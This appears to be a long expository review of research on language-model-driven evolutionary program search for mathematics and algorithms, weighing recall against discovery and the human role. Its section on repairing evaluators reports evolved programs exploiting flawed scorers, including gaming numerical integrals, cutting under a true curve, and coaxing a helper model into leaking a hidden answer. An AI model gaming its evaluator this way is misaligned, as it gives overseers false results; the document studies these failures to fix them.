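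The likeness suggests the model may have remembered the Hill cap, especially since its prompt contained the words "cap set". But a success rate below 3% doesn't look much like recall, and the likeness emerged only after people had simplified the function by hand. The reflections may instead have begun as a coding slip. A programmer comparing a list with its mirror image would pair the first entry with the last. In Python, it is easy to pair position *i* with position −*i* by mistake, which leaves positions 0 and 4 without partners, as in FunSearch's function. Here and in the admissible sets, a quirk of Python's indexing could have produced the structure, and selection could then have kept it because it worked.

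### Recall and recombination

Romera-Paredes and colleagues regard their records as a clear indication that the model did not retrieve the discoveries from its training data. This is right about the finished results, since nobody had published a cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions. It is less convincing about the ingredients, which could all have been in the training data separately. The same argument would not work for a model trained after December 2023 that reaches 512, because the *Nature* paper prints the function and the model might be repeating it.

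An experimenter can control for recall directly by choosing a problem whose solution appeared after the model's training data ends, or by disguising a known problem so that the model can't recognize it. In the Kalman filter experiment by Saketos and colleagues, the model did worse relative to the other methods when the filter was disguised than it did on most of the tasks that came with a description. This isn't a clean test of recall, because the tasks differed in other ways, and disguising a problem removes useful information about it as well as the chance to remember the answer.

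Sodarace comes closer to the other kind of control, because the model's training data contained no examples of it. The training still covered Python and probably some geometry and physics, and the starting program already produced a working robot. The result shows that a model can be useful on a problem absent from its training data, but not that it reasons about the problem.

Without such controls, a result the model recalled can look identical to one it rediscovered. Georgiev and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve on Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. Its four-dimensional construction was identical to a published one outside a three-dimensional slice, apart from trivial changes of variable, and fairly similar inside the slice. The researchers had not given AlphaEvolve the published paper, and they considered the result a great example of the system finding deep structure.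 But the paper, or work based on it, could have been in the model's training data.

Overall, they judge that AlphaEvolve excels at constructions "already within reach of current mathematics" that nobody had found because finding the right combination of standard ideas takes time and effort. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need genuinely new insights. They were judging the models of 2025, and stronger ones may do better. Their description also fits FunSearch's results, where the parts, such as loops, remainders and comparisons between entries, are familiar and only the combination is new.

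### Stating a construction or searching for one

How much mathematics a program contains depends on what it does. Georgiev and colleagues distinguish two ways of using AlphaEvolve. In search mode, each program searches for a better construction than the best so far. In generalizer mode, each program has to build the object for any size and is scored on a range of sizes.

Circle packing illustrates the first kind. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research*, started their search from a program adapted from OpenEvolve. It runs SLSQP, a standard numerical method for optimization with constraints. A model that improves such a program can draw on human knowledge of numerical methods, for example by choosing better starting positions, but the optimizer finds the coordinates of the circles. The final packing may be new even if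 the program contains no new idea about packing. Georgiev and colleagues concede that programs from search mode are hard to interpret, though people can still study the objects these programs find. One such object, for the arithmetic Kakeya conjecture, inspired a paper by Tao.

In generalizer mode, the program has to contain the mathematical idea itself. For Kakeya sets in three dimensions, AlphaEvolve wrote down an explicit set in terms of the remainders that square numbers leave after division by a prime *p*. It works for every prime that is one more than a multiple of 4, and has

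¼*p*³ + ⅞*p*² − ⅛

points. For *p* = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points in the space. The best earlier bound had the same first two terms, so the improvement is slight. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, derived a formula for the size and a proof, and in one instance AlphaProof turned such a proof into a form that a computer can check. A numerical optimizer working on one prime at a time would have produced only separate lists of points. The formula is therefore better evidence that the model can contribute mathematics, although recall remains possible here too.

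The choice of model also seems to matter more in generalizer mode. In search mode, on an autocorrelation inequality, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as one that cost 15 to 30 times as much per token, so running the cheap model many times was the cheapest way to beat the earlier record. In generalizer mode, on Nikodym sets, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. These results are what one would expect if search mode mainly needs competent code and generalizer mode needs more mathematical knowledge, but they cover only two problems.

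FunSearch's priority functions fall between the two modes. They contain no numerical search, but they don't state a construction either, because the skeleton still rejects many of the vectors they rank highly. For the 512-vector cap set, people had to turn the ranking into an explicit description.

### Adding a literature search

If a model already carried all the relevant published ideas from its training, letting it search the literature would add little. Liu and colleagues tested this with a system called DeepEvolve. In each round, language models write research questions, search the web for answers and draft a proposal for a new algorithm. They then turn the proposal into code, and the evaluator scores it as usual. For two tasks, Liu and colleagues compared this with evolution that relied on the model's own knowledge:

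| Task | Starting program | Without literature search | With literature search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting properties of molecules | 0.791 | 0.797 | 0.815 |
| Packing 26 to 32 circles | 0.389 | 2.735 | 2.981 |

The circle result is hard to believe. According to Liu and colleagues, the score is the sum of the radii, averaged over the different numbers of circles. An average of 2.981 would require the circles to cover at least 96% of the square, since equal circles give the largest sum of radii for a given total area. Equal circles can't cover more than about 91% of a plane. By the same calculation, AlphaEvolve's record for 26 circles needs only 84%. Either the evaluator accepted overlapping circles, or the score measures something other than the description suggests.

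The molecule result is more plausible. The literature search raised the gain over the starting program from 0.006 to 0.024. Without it, no later generation improved on the best program from the first. The system with the search added established machine-learning techniques, such as training the network to match different views of the same molecule. The model could evidently use these ideas but hadn't come up with an equally good combination by itself.

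This result comes from a single task, and the versions may have differed in more than access to the literature. DeepEvolve makes extra model calls to plan, write proposals and correct bugs, any of which might help even without new information. A fairer test would give both versions the same steps and number of calls, but have one answer its research questions without access to the literature.

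## Does the model learn from the search or repeat its habits?

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve don't change the language model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) during the search. The model can learn only from the programs and feedback in each prompt, so nothing stops it from repeating a failed attempt that isn't in the prompt.

The programs themselves can carry a lot forward, though. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to fill grids with as many ones as possible without any three rows and three columns having ones at all nine intersections. Despite "Reinforced" in the title, they did not train the models during the search. They settled the maximum for three grid sizes, including 116 ones for 11 × 21, and matched four of seven already known maximums. Of the programs behind these seven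 results, two do little more than print a finished grid, and three others contain a starting grid and improve it by removing ones at random and adding others. Later programs can build on such a grid even though the model has no memory of how the search found it.

### Editing without selection

Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, removed selection to see what a model's edits do by themselves. The model edits a program, then edits the result, and so on for 300 valid edits. Each prompt contains only the current program and the rules of the language, so the model can't tell whether it is repeating itself.

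The programs steer an agent around a grid and are written in a tiny custom language. A simple one might be `IF(IS_WALL(FORWARD), TURN_LEFT, MOVE_FORWARD)`. Gurkan and colleagues counted how many different programs each chain visited, and how many different forms. Two programs have the same form if they differ only in details such as which direction they check or which action they take. The language has four conditions, three directions and four actions, so 192 programs (4 × 3 × 4 × 4) share the form of this example.

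In the main experiment, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite received 50 wordings of the instruction, each with three starting programs. The typical chain visited about ten forms, and 87% visited fewer than 20. The table compares random edits with four of the wordings, for which the researchers ran 30 chains each:

| Source of edits | Different programs | Different forms |
|---|---|---|
| Random edits | about 270 | about 143 |
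| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 |
| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |

Many chains ended in short loops, and one spent most of its 300 steps alternating between two programs. Such alternation can happen when each program is the model's most likely edit of the other. If the model makes the most likely edit 99% of the time, it stays in the loop for 100 steps on average.

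Three of the four instructions ask for a small or slight change, so the model was partly following instructions. The random editor had no such limit and could replace any part of the program, however large. Results also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4 visited as few as six programs, all of one form, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning visited up to 225 forms, more than random edits did. These model comparisons rest on one chain per instruction. Nobody knows whether the loops are as common in Python, which models have seen far more of.

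The experiment also measures how varied the programs are but not how good they are. Random edits produced plenty of variety here, but they did badly in FunSearch.

### Staying close to good solutions

With selection, making small changes to a good program can be an advantage. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in the same evolutionary search on eight tasks. There were two tasks of each kind: planning a short route between cities, writing prompts for another model, finding formulas for oscillators and writing rules for bin packing. On each task, all models started with the same solutions and made ten proposals in each of 30 rounds. Each model ran twice per task, for a total of 72,000 proposals.

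The researchers also measured each model's first-try ability, which was its best score in 12 attempts without any search. The table gives averages over all tasks for six of the models, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model | First try | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3 | 77.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.8 | 76.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.8 | 75.3 |
| Mistral 24B | 42.8 | 81.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.7 | 70.0 |
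| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18.0 | 59.3 |

Models that did better on the first try usually did better after the search, but Mistral 24B, which ranked in the middle on the first try, had the best final average. Zhang and colleagues describe the successful models as "local refiners", which make small changes and often improve on the parent. First-try ability and typical edit size together explained 20% of the variation in final scores. Adding the share of proposals that beat their parents raised this to 37%, and first-try ability was no longer statistically significant.

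That result is partly circular, because a search that improves often is likely to end well, and the researchers measured the share of improvements in the same runs whose outcome it was meant to explain. A second experiment gives better evidence. The researchers replaced some of a strong refiner's proposals with those of a weak refiner that had similar first-try ability. The more they replaced, the worse the results became on route planning and bin packing, though less consistently on prompt writing. They concede that the two models may also have differed in other ways.

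First-try ability may also have explained little because the test of it was crude. On bin packing, eight of the 15 models got the same first-try score, 31.5, probably because they all repeated best fit, which the prompt gave as an example. After the search, these eight scored between 48.5 and 92.0. A model's chance of writing a good program from scratch is evidently a poor guide to *p*, its chance of improving a program that is already good.

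Models whose proposals differed more from earlier ones did no better overall. Novelty made an improvement more likely only when the proposals in a round stayed fairly close together. This is consistent with the finding that models fall into loops, because a model that stays close to programs the evaluator has picked is using what the search has found, whereas a model in a loop returns to the same form out of habit, regardless of the scores.

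All 15 models are old or small by the standards of 2026, so the ranking itself is of little use now. Bhan and colleagues used newer models and report that cheap ones could design a basic program for the grid problem, but that the last improvements needed Claude Opus 4.6. They gave the models different stages of the work and didn't compare them directly, so this is only their impression.

### What the edits change

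Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, collected 121 runs of OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and two similar systems, with five models and 16 tasks. Six tasks were mathematical and ten came from programming contests. They then had a language model sort all 10,479 edits into nine types:

| Type | Example from the runs |
|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | change one constant |
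| Local refinement | add a bonus to an existing scoring formula |
| Architectural change | replace a search over many sizes with a direct rule |
| Composition | add a new kind of move to an existing search |
| Efficiency | sort only the part of a list that matters |
| Bug fix | check whether a function has failed before using its result |
| Pruning | delete the last phase of an optimization |
| Refactor | move a definition without changing what the program does |
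| External dependency | import a software library |

About two-thirds of the edits received more than one label. Hyperparameter tuning was the most common, but other types were more likely to help. The odds of raising the score were 3.58 times as high for edits involving an external library, 1.61 times as high for efficiency edits and 1.55 times as high for architectural changes. For example, if one in five edits without an external library raised the score, almost half of those with one would. These three types were fairly rare, at roughly 1%, 4% and 10% of all edits.

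The figure for external libraries is the least reliable because it is based on 104 edits, and this was the one label that failed when a person checked 200 of the model's classifications. The main example is also misleading. An edit to a ShinkaEvolve program added JAX and Optax, two libraries for numerical optimization, and raised the score by 0.991. But the parent contained no working code, only a comment with instructions to paste the original program there, so almost any complete program would have been a large improvement.

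A change of approach doesn't require a new idea either. One contest program needed a certain number of different graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. It tried many numbers of points and estimated a score for each. An edit replaced this search with a direct rule, whose first case uses four points if the program needs at most 11 graphs. The old code already used the textbook fact that four points allow exactly 11 different graphs.

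### Going round in circles

A series of edits from OpenEvolve shows how much of a run can be tuning. The program tackled the Heilbronn problem of spreading out points with simulated annealing, which moves the points at random and sometimes accepts a worse arrangement. It accepts worse arrangements less often as a "temperature" falls, and the cooling rate sets how fast the temperature falls.

At iteration 38, an edit deleted the program's final phase. It also cut the number of restarts from 35 to 25, lengthened each attempt from 250,000 to 280,000 steps and changed the cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99993. The score rose by 0.067. At iteration 40, an edit that changed only the cooling rate added 0.015 to the score.

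In one such run, the search kept returning to a cooling rate of 0.99992. One edit changed the rate to 0.99988, which makes the temperature halve every 5,800 steps instead of every 8,700. Another edit restored 0.99992 within five iterations, and the search later dropped and restored that value again.

Pelleriti and colleagues found this kind of repetition in nearly every run. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines that edits added had previously been deleted. According to the appendix, this figure also includes lines that differ only in their numbers, and changes to comments or spacing, although the abstract describes the lines as exact copies. The share grew during 118 of the 121 runs. Some growth is inevitable because deleted lines accumulate, but the repetition is consistent with a model that can't see what the search has already rejected.

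To find out how much of a run's progress was just tuning, the researchers had a conventional optimizer adjust the constants in 36 programs from the middle of runs. It tried 24 combinations of values for each program, kept the rest of the program fixed, and improved 22 of the 36. Fifteen of the tuned programs were also compared with the best program of the whole run, and 13 matched or beat it. On one Heilbronn run, evolution reached 0.521 after 100 iterations, while tuning an intermediate program reached 0.886.

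In the later stages of these mathematical runs, the model was therefore often an inefficient way to choose numbers. Random changes to the constants might have worked almost as well at that point, though they couldn't have produced the program itself. The optimizer also relied partly on a language model, which picked the constants worth tuning and suggested a range for each. The result doesn't hold everywhere, since tuning hardly improved FunSearch's rules for bin packing.

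The large improvements were hard to repeat. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs, most of which had set a new best score, and sent each one's original prompt to a model ten more times. The new programs almost always ran, but they were almost never identical to the original and typically scored 76% as high. They conclude that the score gain is "broadly reproducible". I doubt this, because the 76% measures the total score, not the gain over the parent program. If an edit raises a score from 2.60 to 2.63, the parent already has 99% of the new score, and a replay at 76% would score about 2.00, far below the parent.

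### Training the model during the search

A model can learn more from its attempts if the system also updates the model's weights. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called TTT-Discover that does this with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce answers that earned a high reward. The evaluator provides the reward, and the model trains on its own attempts at the one problem it is trying to solve.

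In each of 50 rounds, the model writes 512 answers, in eight groups of 64. All answers in a group start from the same earlier solution. Ordinary reinforcement learning would compare each reward with the group's average, which favours answers that are reliably good. TTT-Discover only needs one excellent answer, so it gives an answer with reward *R* the weight

*w* = exp(*βR*) / (average of exp(*βR*) over the group),

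and raises or lowers the answer's probability according to *w* − 1. A separate penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. For a group of four answers and *β* = 20, the two methods give:

| Reward | Ordinary: reward minus average | TTT-Discover: *w* − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.7 | −1.00 |
| 0.9 | +0.2 | −0.57 |
| 0.9 | +0.2 | −0.57 |
| 1.0 | +0.3 | +2.15 |

The ordinary method reinforces all three decent answers about equally, while TTT-Discover reinforces only the best. With both methods, failed attempts that never appear in a prompt still affect later proposals.

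In the run on the first autocorrelation inequality, early programs used gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the heights in a step function to lower the score (lower is better). Trying and improving versions of this method brought the score down to about 1.510, close to the best human result. The model then mostly used linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under many constraints that mathematicians had already applied to this problem, and reached about 1.504. Finally, its programs focused only on the constraints that were close to their limits, which led to a record of 1.50287. Yuksekgonul and colleagues didn't suggest methods during the run, but the techniques are all familiar in optimization, so training probably helped the model choose and combine what it already knew.

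The table compares TTT-Discover with two methods that used the same open model, gpt-oss-120b, without training it. Each method could generate up to 25,600 answers. The last row shows the running time of a GPU program in microseconds.

| Problem | OpenEvolve | Independent sampling | TTT-Discover | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap ↓ | 0.380965 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 | 0.380927 |
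| First autocorrelation inequality ↓ | 1.50719 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 | 1.50973 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality ↑ | 0.9449 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 | 0.9015 |
| Graphics program ↓ | – | 5,390 | 1,161 | 1,371 |

TTT-Discover beat both frozen-model baselines in every comparison, but neither baseline isolates the effect of training. Independent sampling also lacks the stored solutions that TTT-Discover builds on, and OpenEvolve's prompts grew so long that many of its answers were cut off. The graphics contest's organizers judged that the winning program used a strategy similar to the best human ones but executed it better.

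### The same search with and without training

In *ThetaEvolve*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison by running one evolutionary system with and without training, using two small open models with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. The figures are averages over three runs. In the last column, the frozen model wrote more programs than in the other two columns, three times as many for the smaller model and about one and a half times as many for the larger.

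| Task and model size | Trained | Frozen | Frozen, more programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles, 1.5B ↑ | 2.350 | 2.027 | 2.099 |
| Packing 26 circles, 8B ↑ | 2.63598 | 2.63542 | 2.63595 |
| Third autocorrelation inequality, 1.5B ↓ | 1.641 | 1.683 | 1.677 |
| Third autocorrelation inequality, 8B ↓ | 1.521 | 1.550 | 1.549 |
| Hadamard matrix, 1.5B ↑ | 0.481 | 0.326 | 0.492 |
| Hadamard matrix, 8B ↑ | 0.570 | 0.550 | 0.552 |
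| Second autocorrelation inequality, 8B ↑ | 0.944 | 0.941 | 0.942 |

With equal numbers of programs, training helped in all seven cases, and in six it also beat the longer frozen run. The gain on circle packing was large for the small model and tiny for the larger one, which was already close to the record. Training also takes computing time, so the budgets are equal only in number of programs. Another table in the paper lists the small model's trained score on circle packing as coming from as many programs as the longer frozen run wrote. Even if that count is right, the trained model would still be well ahead.

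Training did not replace evolution. When Wang and colleagues trained the model but always gave it the initial program, the trained model did much worse than a frozen model with evolution. The model is so unlikely to turn the initial program into a good final one in a single edit that it almost never gets rewarded for doing so. Evolution supplies intermediate programs that the model has a reasonable chance of improving.

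What the model learned is less clear. Wang and colleagues froze the small model after training it on circle packing and used it on other problems. On average, it made more progress than the original model on those as well, so at least part of what it had learned was a general skill at improving programs rather than knowledge of circles. In another test, they rewarded the small model just for making a valid edit. This gave no improvement over keeping the original model frozen, so learning the required format can't explain the gain. But the reward also went to edits whose programs crashed, so much of the trained model's advantage may still have come from learning to write code that runs.

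In these systems, part of the prior comes from the model's own scored attempts at the problem, as in AlphaZero, rather than from human text. This partly answers Sutton's complaint that language models don't learn from what happens to them. The human contribution remains large, because training can only reinforce what the model has already written, and its first attempts come from what it learned from people. A long run could move far from that starting point, but the run on the autocorrelation inequality didn't need to move far from it.

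*Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) separates choosing ideas from writing code. Its system trains only the small model that proposes high-level changes, not the larger model that writes the solutions. Comparing the small model before and after training, with the same larger model writing the code, would show whether a search can learn better ideas about a problem rather than only better programming.

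## How much of the insight comes from the people who set up the search?

People make many decisions before the model writes its first edit. They supply:

- the problem, which has to be one whose solutions a computer can score;
- the formulation, which determines what a program may output and therefore the search space, the set of solutions that the search can reach;
- the evaluator;
- the skeleton;
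- the starting program;
- any hints in the prompt.

The people who set up the search already narrow it considerably by choosing the problem. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev and colleagues explain that AlphaEvolve could often look only for good constructions, not for proofs that no better one exists.

### The skeleton and the starting program

The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* describes a version of FunSearch without its skeleton. The model had to write a program that lists all candidate vectors in order, rather than a function that scores one vector at a time. A fixed greedy routine then built the set from that list. None of this version's five runs built a full-size *I*(15,10), compared with two of five for the normal system, and its average result was much worse.

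People still helped this version a lot by supplying the greedy routine and restricting the search to symmetric sets. In principle, it could reach the same sets as before, since any ranking gives an ordered list and any ordered list gives a ranking. The skeleton made better solutions easier to write by reducing the task to a short function, but it didn't make new solutions possible.

A good starting program can help in a similar way. One of the 67 problems in Georgiev and colleagues' study is to write *N*! as a product of *N* whole numbers so that the smallest is as large as possible. For *N* = 5, the best answer is 120 = 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 5, where the smallest factor is 2. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found elaborate greedy methods but not the algorithm that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland had posted online. Giving it Sutherland's code helped for large *N*. The evolved programs called the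 code once to get a good first factorization, then improved it by other means. For *N* = 180, they raised the smallest factor from 51 to 54, which is optimal. For *N* = 460, they raised it from 135 to 138, short of the optimal 141.

### Hints about circle packing

Gideoni and colleagues tested the effect of hints by running ShinkaEvolve on the 26-circle problem with two prompts and the same starting program. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt includes the record to beat, a recommendation to use SLSQP, the standard optimizer mentioned earlier, and tips such as "The optimal arrangement likely involves variable-sized circles" and "Consider strategic placement of circles at square corners and edges". The other prompt describes the task with very little advice. ShinkaEvolve reached its best known result in all three runs with the default prompt but in only one of three with the other.

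Six runs are too few to show whether the tips helped. If they made no difference and four of the six runs succeeded, all three runs with tips would be among those four 20% of the time by chance. But the result is still a reason for caution when comparing systems, because one can look more efficient than another just because its developers wrote a more helpful prompt.

The same tips made the two simple sampling methods slightly worse. The sum of the radii fell from 2.632 to 2.626 for independent sampling and from 2.636 to 2.621 for sequential sampling. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the tips to correct mistakes they had seen it make, so the tips don't suit methods that make different mistakes.

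A different kind of help did work for independent sampling. In an earlier version of the study, the prompt included a function that uses linear programming to compute the best possible radii for any given set of centres. The model's programs then only had to find the 52 coordinates of the centres instead of all 78 numbers, and 1,000 independent samples were enough to match ShinkaEvolve's best result.

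### Expert advice across 67 problems

Georgiev and colleagues found that an insightful piece of expert advice "almost always led to significantly better results". They also report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. They give no overall figures for this, but they ran several problems with and without advice, as they did with the Nikodym sets described earlier:

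| Problem | Without advice | Advice | With advice | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference bases ↓ | no better than the record of 2.6571 | code for a known construction | 2.6390 | at least 2.434 |
| Erdős discrepancy ↑ | 200 | try multiplicative sequences | 380 | 1,160 |
| Hardy–Littlewood inequality ↑ | 1.5 | ideas from an earlier construction | about 1.533 | 1.5675 |

A difference basis is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to *n*. Its score is the square of its size divided by *n*, and lower is better. The set {0, 1, 4, 6} gives every difference from 1 to 6 and scores 16/6, or about 2.67. The old record of 2.6571 used 128 numbers to cover everything up to 6,166. AlphaEvolve beat it only after the researchers gave it working code for Singer difference sets, a classical construction. The new record therefore partly extends known mathematics that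 people had picked out as relevant.

In the discrepancy problem, the aim is to write the longest sequence of +1s and −1s in which, for every *d*, the running total of the terms at positions *d*, 2*d*, 3*d* and so on stays between −2 and 2. In a multiplicative sequence, the sign at position 15 is the product of the signs at positions 3 and 5, and likewise for other pairs of numbers without common factors. Advice in the prompt to try such sequences nearly doubled the length that AlphaEvolve reached in the same time, but the result was still only a third of the optimum. The longest exactly multiplicative solution has 344 terms, so the best answer is not multiplicative. AlphaEvolve got past 344 because the prompt also allowed sequences that were only approximately multiplicative.

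Advice can confine a search as well as speed it up. Georgiev and colleagues observe that AlphaEvolve gets as much as it can out of the advice while keeping its gist. On the Hardy–Littlewood problem, which concerns a constant in an inequality about local averages, the sequences it produced were essentially variations of the hint.

AlphaEvolve had another success after researchers gave it detailed advice. The task was to choose as many points as possible on a 64 × 64 grid without any three forming an isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers had found 110 points and guessed that 112 were possible, but failed to find them despite months of attempts. Georgiev and colleagues studied the earlier solutions and told AlphaEvolve that the best ones were probably almost symmetric in four ways, with axes that might miss the centre of the grid and most points near the edge. AlphaEvolve found 112 points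 after a few days. The researchers describe no run without the advice, so we can't tell how much it contributed.

AlphaEvolve also set records without hints. It raised the lower bound on an exponent from 1.0598 to 1.1219 in a problem about how many more sums than differences a set of whole numbers can have. In another test, the researchers hid the problem and asked only for a function that maximizes a secret score related to number theory. The score measured the strength of the lower bound that the function gave on the density of prime numbers. The model identified the Möbius function, the usual ingredient in such bounds, as important and reached 0.938. The classical method gives 0.9926, and the true value is 1.

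### Changing the formulation

The clearest evidence for the human contribution comes from the uncertainty inequality, one of the nine problems on which Gideoni and colleagues compared methods at $20 each. It concerns a function *f* and its Fourier transform, which describes *f* as a mixture of waves. *A*(*f*) is the distance from zero beyond which *f* is never negative. If *f* is symmetric and neither it nor its transform is positive at zero, the product of *A*(*f*) and the same distance for the transform is always at least some positive constant *C*, whose exact value is unknown. The product for any such function is an upper bound on *C*, so the task is to find a function that makes the product small.

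Mathematicians simplified the search by using functions that equal their own Fourier transform, so that the product is just *A*(*f*)². They built these functions as

*f*(*x*) = [*α*₀*H*₀(*y*) + *α*₁*H*₄(*y*) + *α*₂*H*₈(*y*) + …] exp(−*πx*²), with *y* = √(2*π*) *x*.

Here *Hₖ* is the Hermite polynomial of degree *k*, and the coefficients must make *f*(0) = 0. With only *H*₀ = 1 and *H*₄(*y*) = 16*y*⁴ − 48*y*² + 12, there is nothing to search for, because this condition forces the polynomial to be a multiple of 16*y*²(*y*² − 3). The polynomial stops being negative at *y*² = 3, which gives a bound of 3/(2*π*), or about 0.477.

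Each additional polynomial adds one number to choose:

| Highest polynomial | Numbers to choose | Upper bound on *C* |
|---|---|---|
| *H*₄ | 0 | 0.477 |
| *H*₈ | 1 | 0.361 |
| *H*₁₂ | 2 | 0.3521 |
| *H*₂₈ | 6 | 0.3482 |

The second row comes from the same kind of calculation as the first. The third is the formulation AlphaEvolve used. It has four coefficients, but effectively only two are free, because the condition at zero fixes one and multiplying the whole function by a positive number doesn't change where it stops being negative. Earlier mathematicians had reached 0.3523 with this formulation. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both sampling methods all reached 0.3521, which is unsurprising with so few numbers to choose.

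Gideoni and colleagues then allowed polynomials up to *H*₂₈. They also rescaled each polynomial so that its leading coefficient is 1. The leading coefficient of *H*₂₈ is otherwise 2²⁸, or about 268 million, and such large numbers cause rounding errors. The rescaling only makes the same functions easier to compute, but the extra polynomials enlarge the search space. The larger space still includes every old function, with the new coefficients set to zero, so the best possible bound can't get worse. ShinkaEvolve and both sampling methods found 0.3482 on the same $20 budget. This improvement of 0.0039 is about 20 times what AlphaEvolve had gained under the old formulation.

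Mathematicians had already done better than 0.3482, according to Georgiev and colleagues, with a published bound of 0.32831 and an announced one of 0.3102. The published bound came from describing similar functions by the points where they touch zero without crossing it, instead of by their coefficients. When the researchers gave AlphaEvolve this formulation, it matched 0.32831 with six such points and reached 0.3216 with twelve. A function with twelve such points needs a polynomial of degree at least 48, so this was a much larger search space again. The researchers suspect that reaching 0.3102 might require yet another setup, because the best function may not be smooth enough for this one.

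Gideoni and colleagues also changed three other problems, but in the opposite direction, by making the search spaces smaller:

| Problem | Restriction | Restricted result | Best result without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles ↑ | no radius above 0.1 | 2.514 | about 2.64 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality ↑ | 10 steps | 0.867–0.868 | about 0.896 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap ↓ | 10 steps | 0.3824 | 0.3809 |

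The results had to get worse, since good packings include circles with a radius of about 0.13, and a function with many steps can do things that one with ten can't. ShinkaEvolve and the two sampling methods ended up at almost the same value each time, which is more informative because it suggests that the search space, not the search method, limited the results.

Gideoni and colleagues conclude that people should enlarge search spaces to get better results. That is good advice when every method has reached the limit of the current space. When a search is still far from the limit, a smaller space can be better, as it was when the FunSearch team limited *I*(15,10) to symmetric sets. Deciding which situation applies takes some understanding of the problem, and people made that decision in both cases.

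### Repairing the evaluator

An evolutionary search favors any program that scores well, including one that exploits a mistake in the evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues ran into this on the first problem of their project, which asked for a function that maximizes a score based on integrals. The evaluator approximated the integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve always produced highly irregular functions that exploited the approximation to get impossibly high scores. The researchers would now allow only step functions with fixed step widths, a smaller search space that is harder to abuse.

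A subtler mistake occurred in a problem about graphs. The goal was to find the smallest possible share of triples that form triangles when lines join a given share of all pairs of points. Each program had to return 100 graphs. The evaluator plotted each graph as a dot, with its share of joined pairs on one axis and its share of triangles on the other. It then connected the dots with straight lines and measured the area underneath, which the search tried to minimize.

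The true curve bulges upwards in places, so a straight line between two valid dots can pass below it, through combinations that no graph can have. The evolved programs placed their dots so that the lines cut off as much of these bulges as possible. Mathematicians had already proved the correct curve, so the researchers could recognise the mistake when the programs scored better than the optimum. On an open problem, the researchers would have had no such curve to compare with.

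They repaired the evaluator by replacing the straight lines with bounds that hold for every graph. Removing joined pairs never creates triangles, so each dot also gives a valid limit for all smaller shares of joined pairs. Joining more pairs raises the share of triangles by at most three times the increase in the share of joined pairs, which gives a limit for larger shares. With these bounds, the search converged on the correct curve.

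In another experiment, the programs had to identify a hidden function and could pay to question a cheap language model that knew it. The best programs asked questions that led the model to reveal the answer. For instance, it would repeat the formula while discussing whether the function was periodic. The researchers then limited the model to answering "yes" or "no", which removed the loophole, though it still often answered difficult questions wrongly.

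Evaluators also need to reward partial progress. For the question of whether seven identical, infinitely long cylinders can all touch one another, the researchers measured how far each pair was from touching. Counting only the pairs that touch would have given no credit for a pair that almost did. Mathematicians had already proved that a perfect arrangement exists, and AlphaEvolve came extremely close to one within two hours.

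The choice of test cases also matters. One problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad is to find the fewest rectangular tiles that cover all but one square in each row and column of an *n* × *n* grid. The prompt specified a method that works for every *n*, but the evaluator tested only values of *n* that are perfect squares, such as 36. AlphaEvolve found optimal tilings for all perfect squares, while its results for other sizes were inconsistent.

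### Unreported work

Readers can't easily judge the human contribution if developers publish only their successes. In June 2025, Davis complained that Google DeepMind had tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems but identified only the 13 on which it set records. He also asked how many hours people had spent, how many settings they had tried and how much computing they had used, for failures as well as successes. AlphaEvolve has many optional settings, and finding good ones can take a lot of experience, so he thought it unclear how well the system works "out of the box". FunSearch's code is public, but Jordan Ellenberg told Davis that building a version mathematicians could use in practice had taken "some serious work".

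*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (November 2025) answered part of this complaint. Its 67 problems include many on which AlphaEvolve only matched or fell short of earlier results, and some that the researchers tried only briefly. They say preparation took no more than a few hours per problem on average. For one problem about routing in communication networks, they estimate that AlphaEvolve reduced the human effort from weeks to hours.

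The study gives running times for some problems, but no consistent record of the human hours, attempts and computing each one took. The average also seems to cover only the setup of individual problems, not the time the researchers spent learning to use AlphaEvolve well. They got better at writing prompts as they went along, and invented search mode only after their first attempt had failed, so a newcomer might need much longer.

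### Could models do this work too?

This evidence shows that people supplied important ideas, but it doesn't show that only people could have. Adding more polynomials to the uncertainty inequality is a fairly obvious idea, and a capable model might well suggest it. Gideoni and colleagues note that existing systems usually leave the formulation to people. Their experiment doesn't test whether a model could choose a good one, because they wrote the new formulation themselves and gave it to every method.

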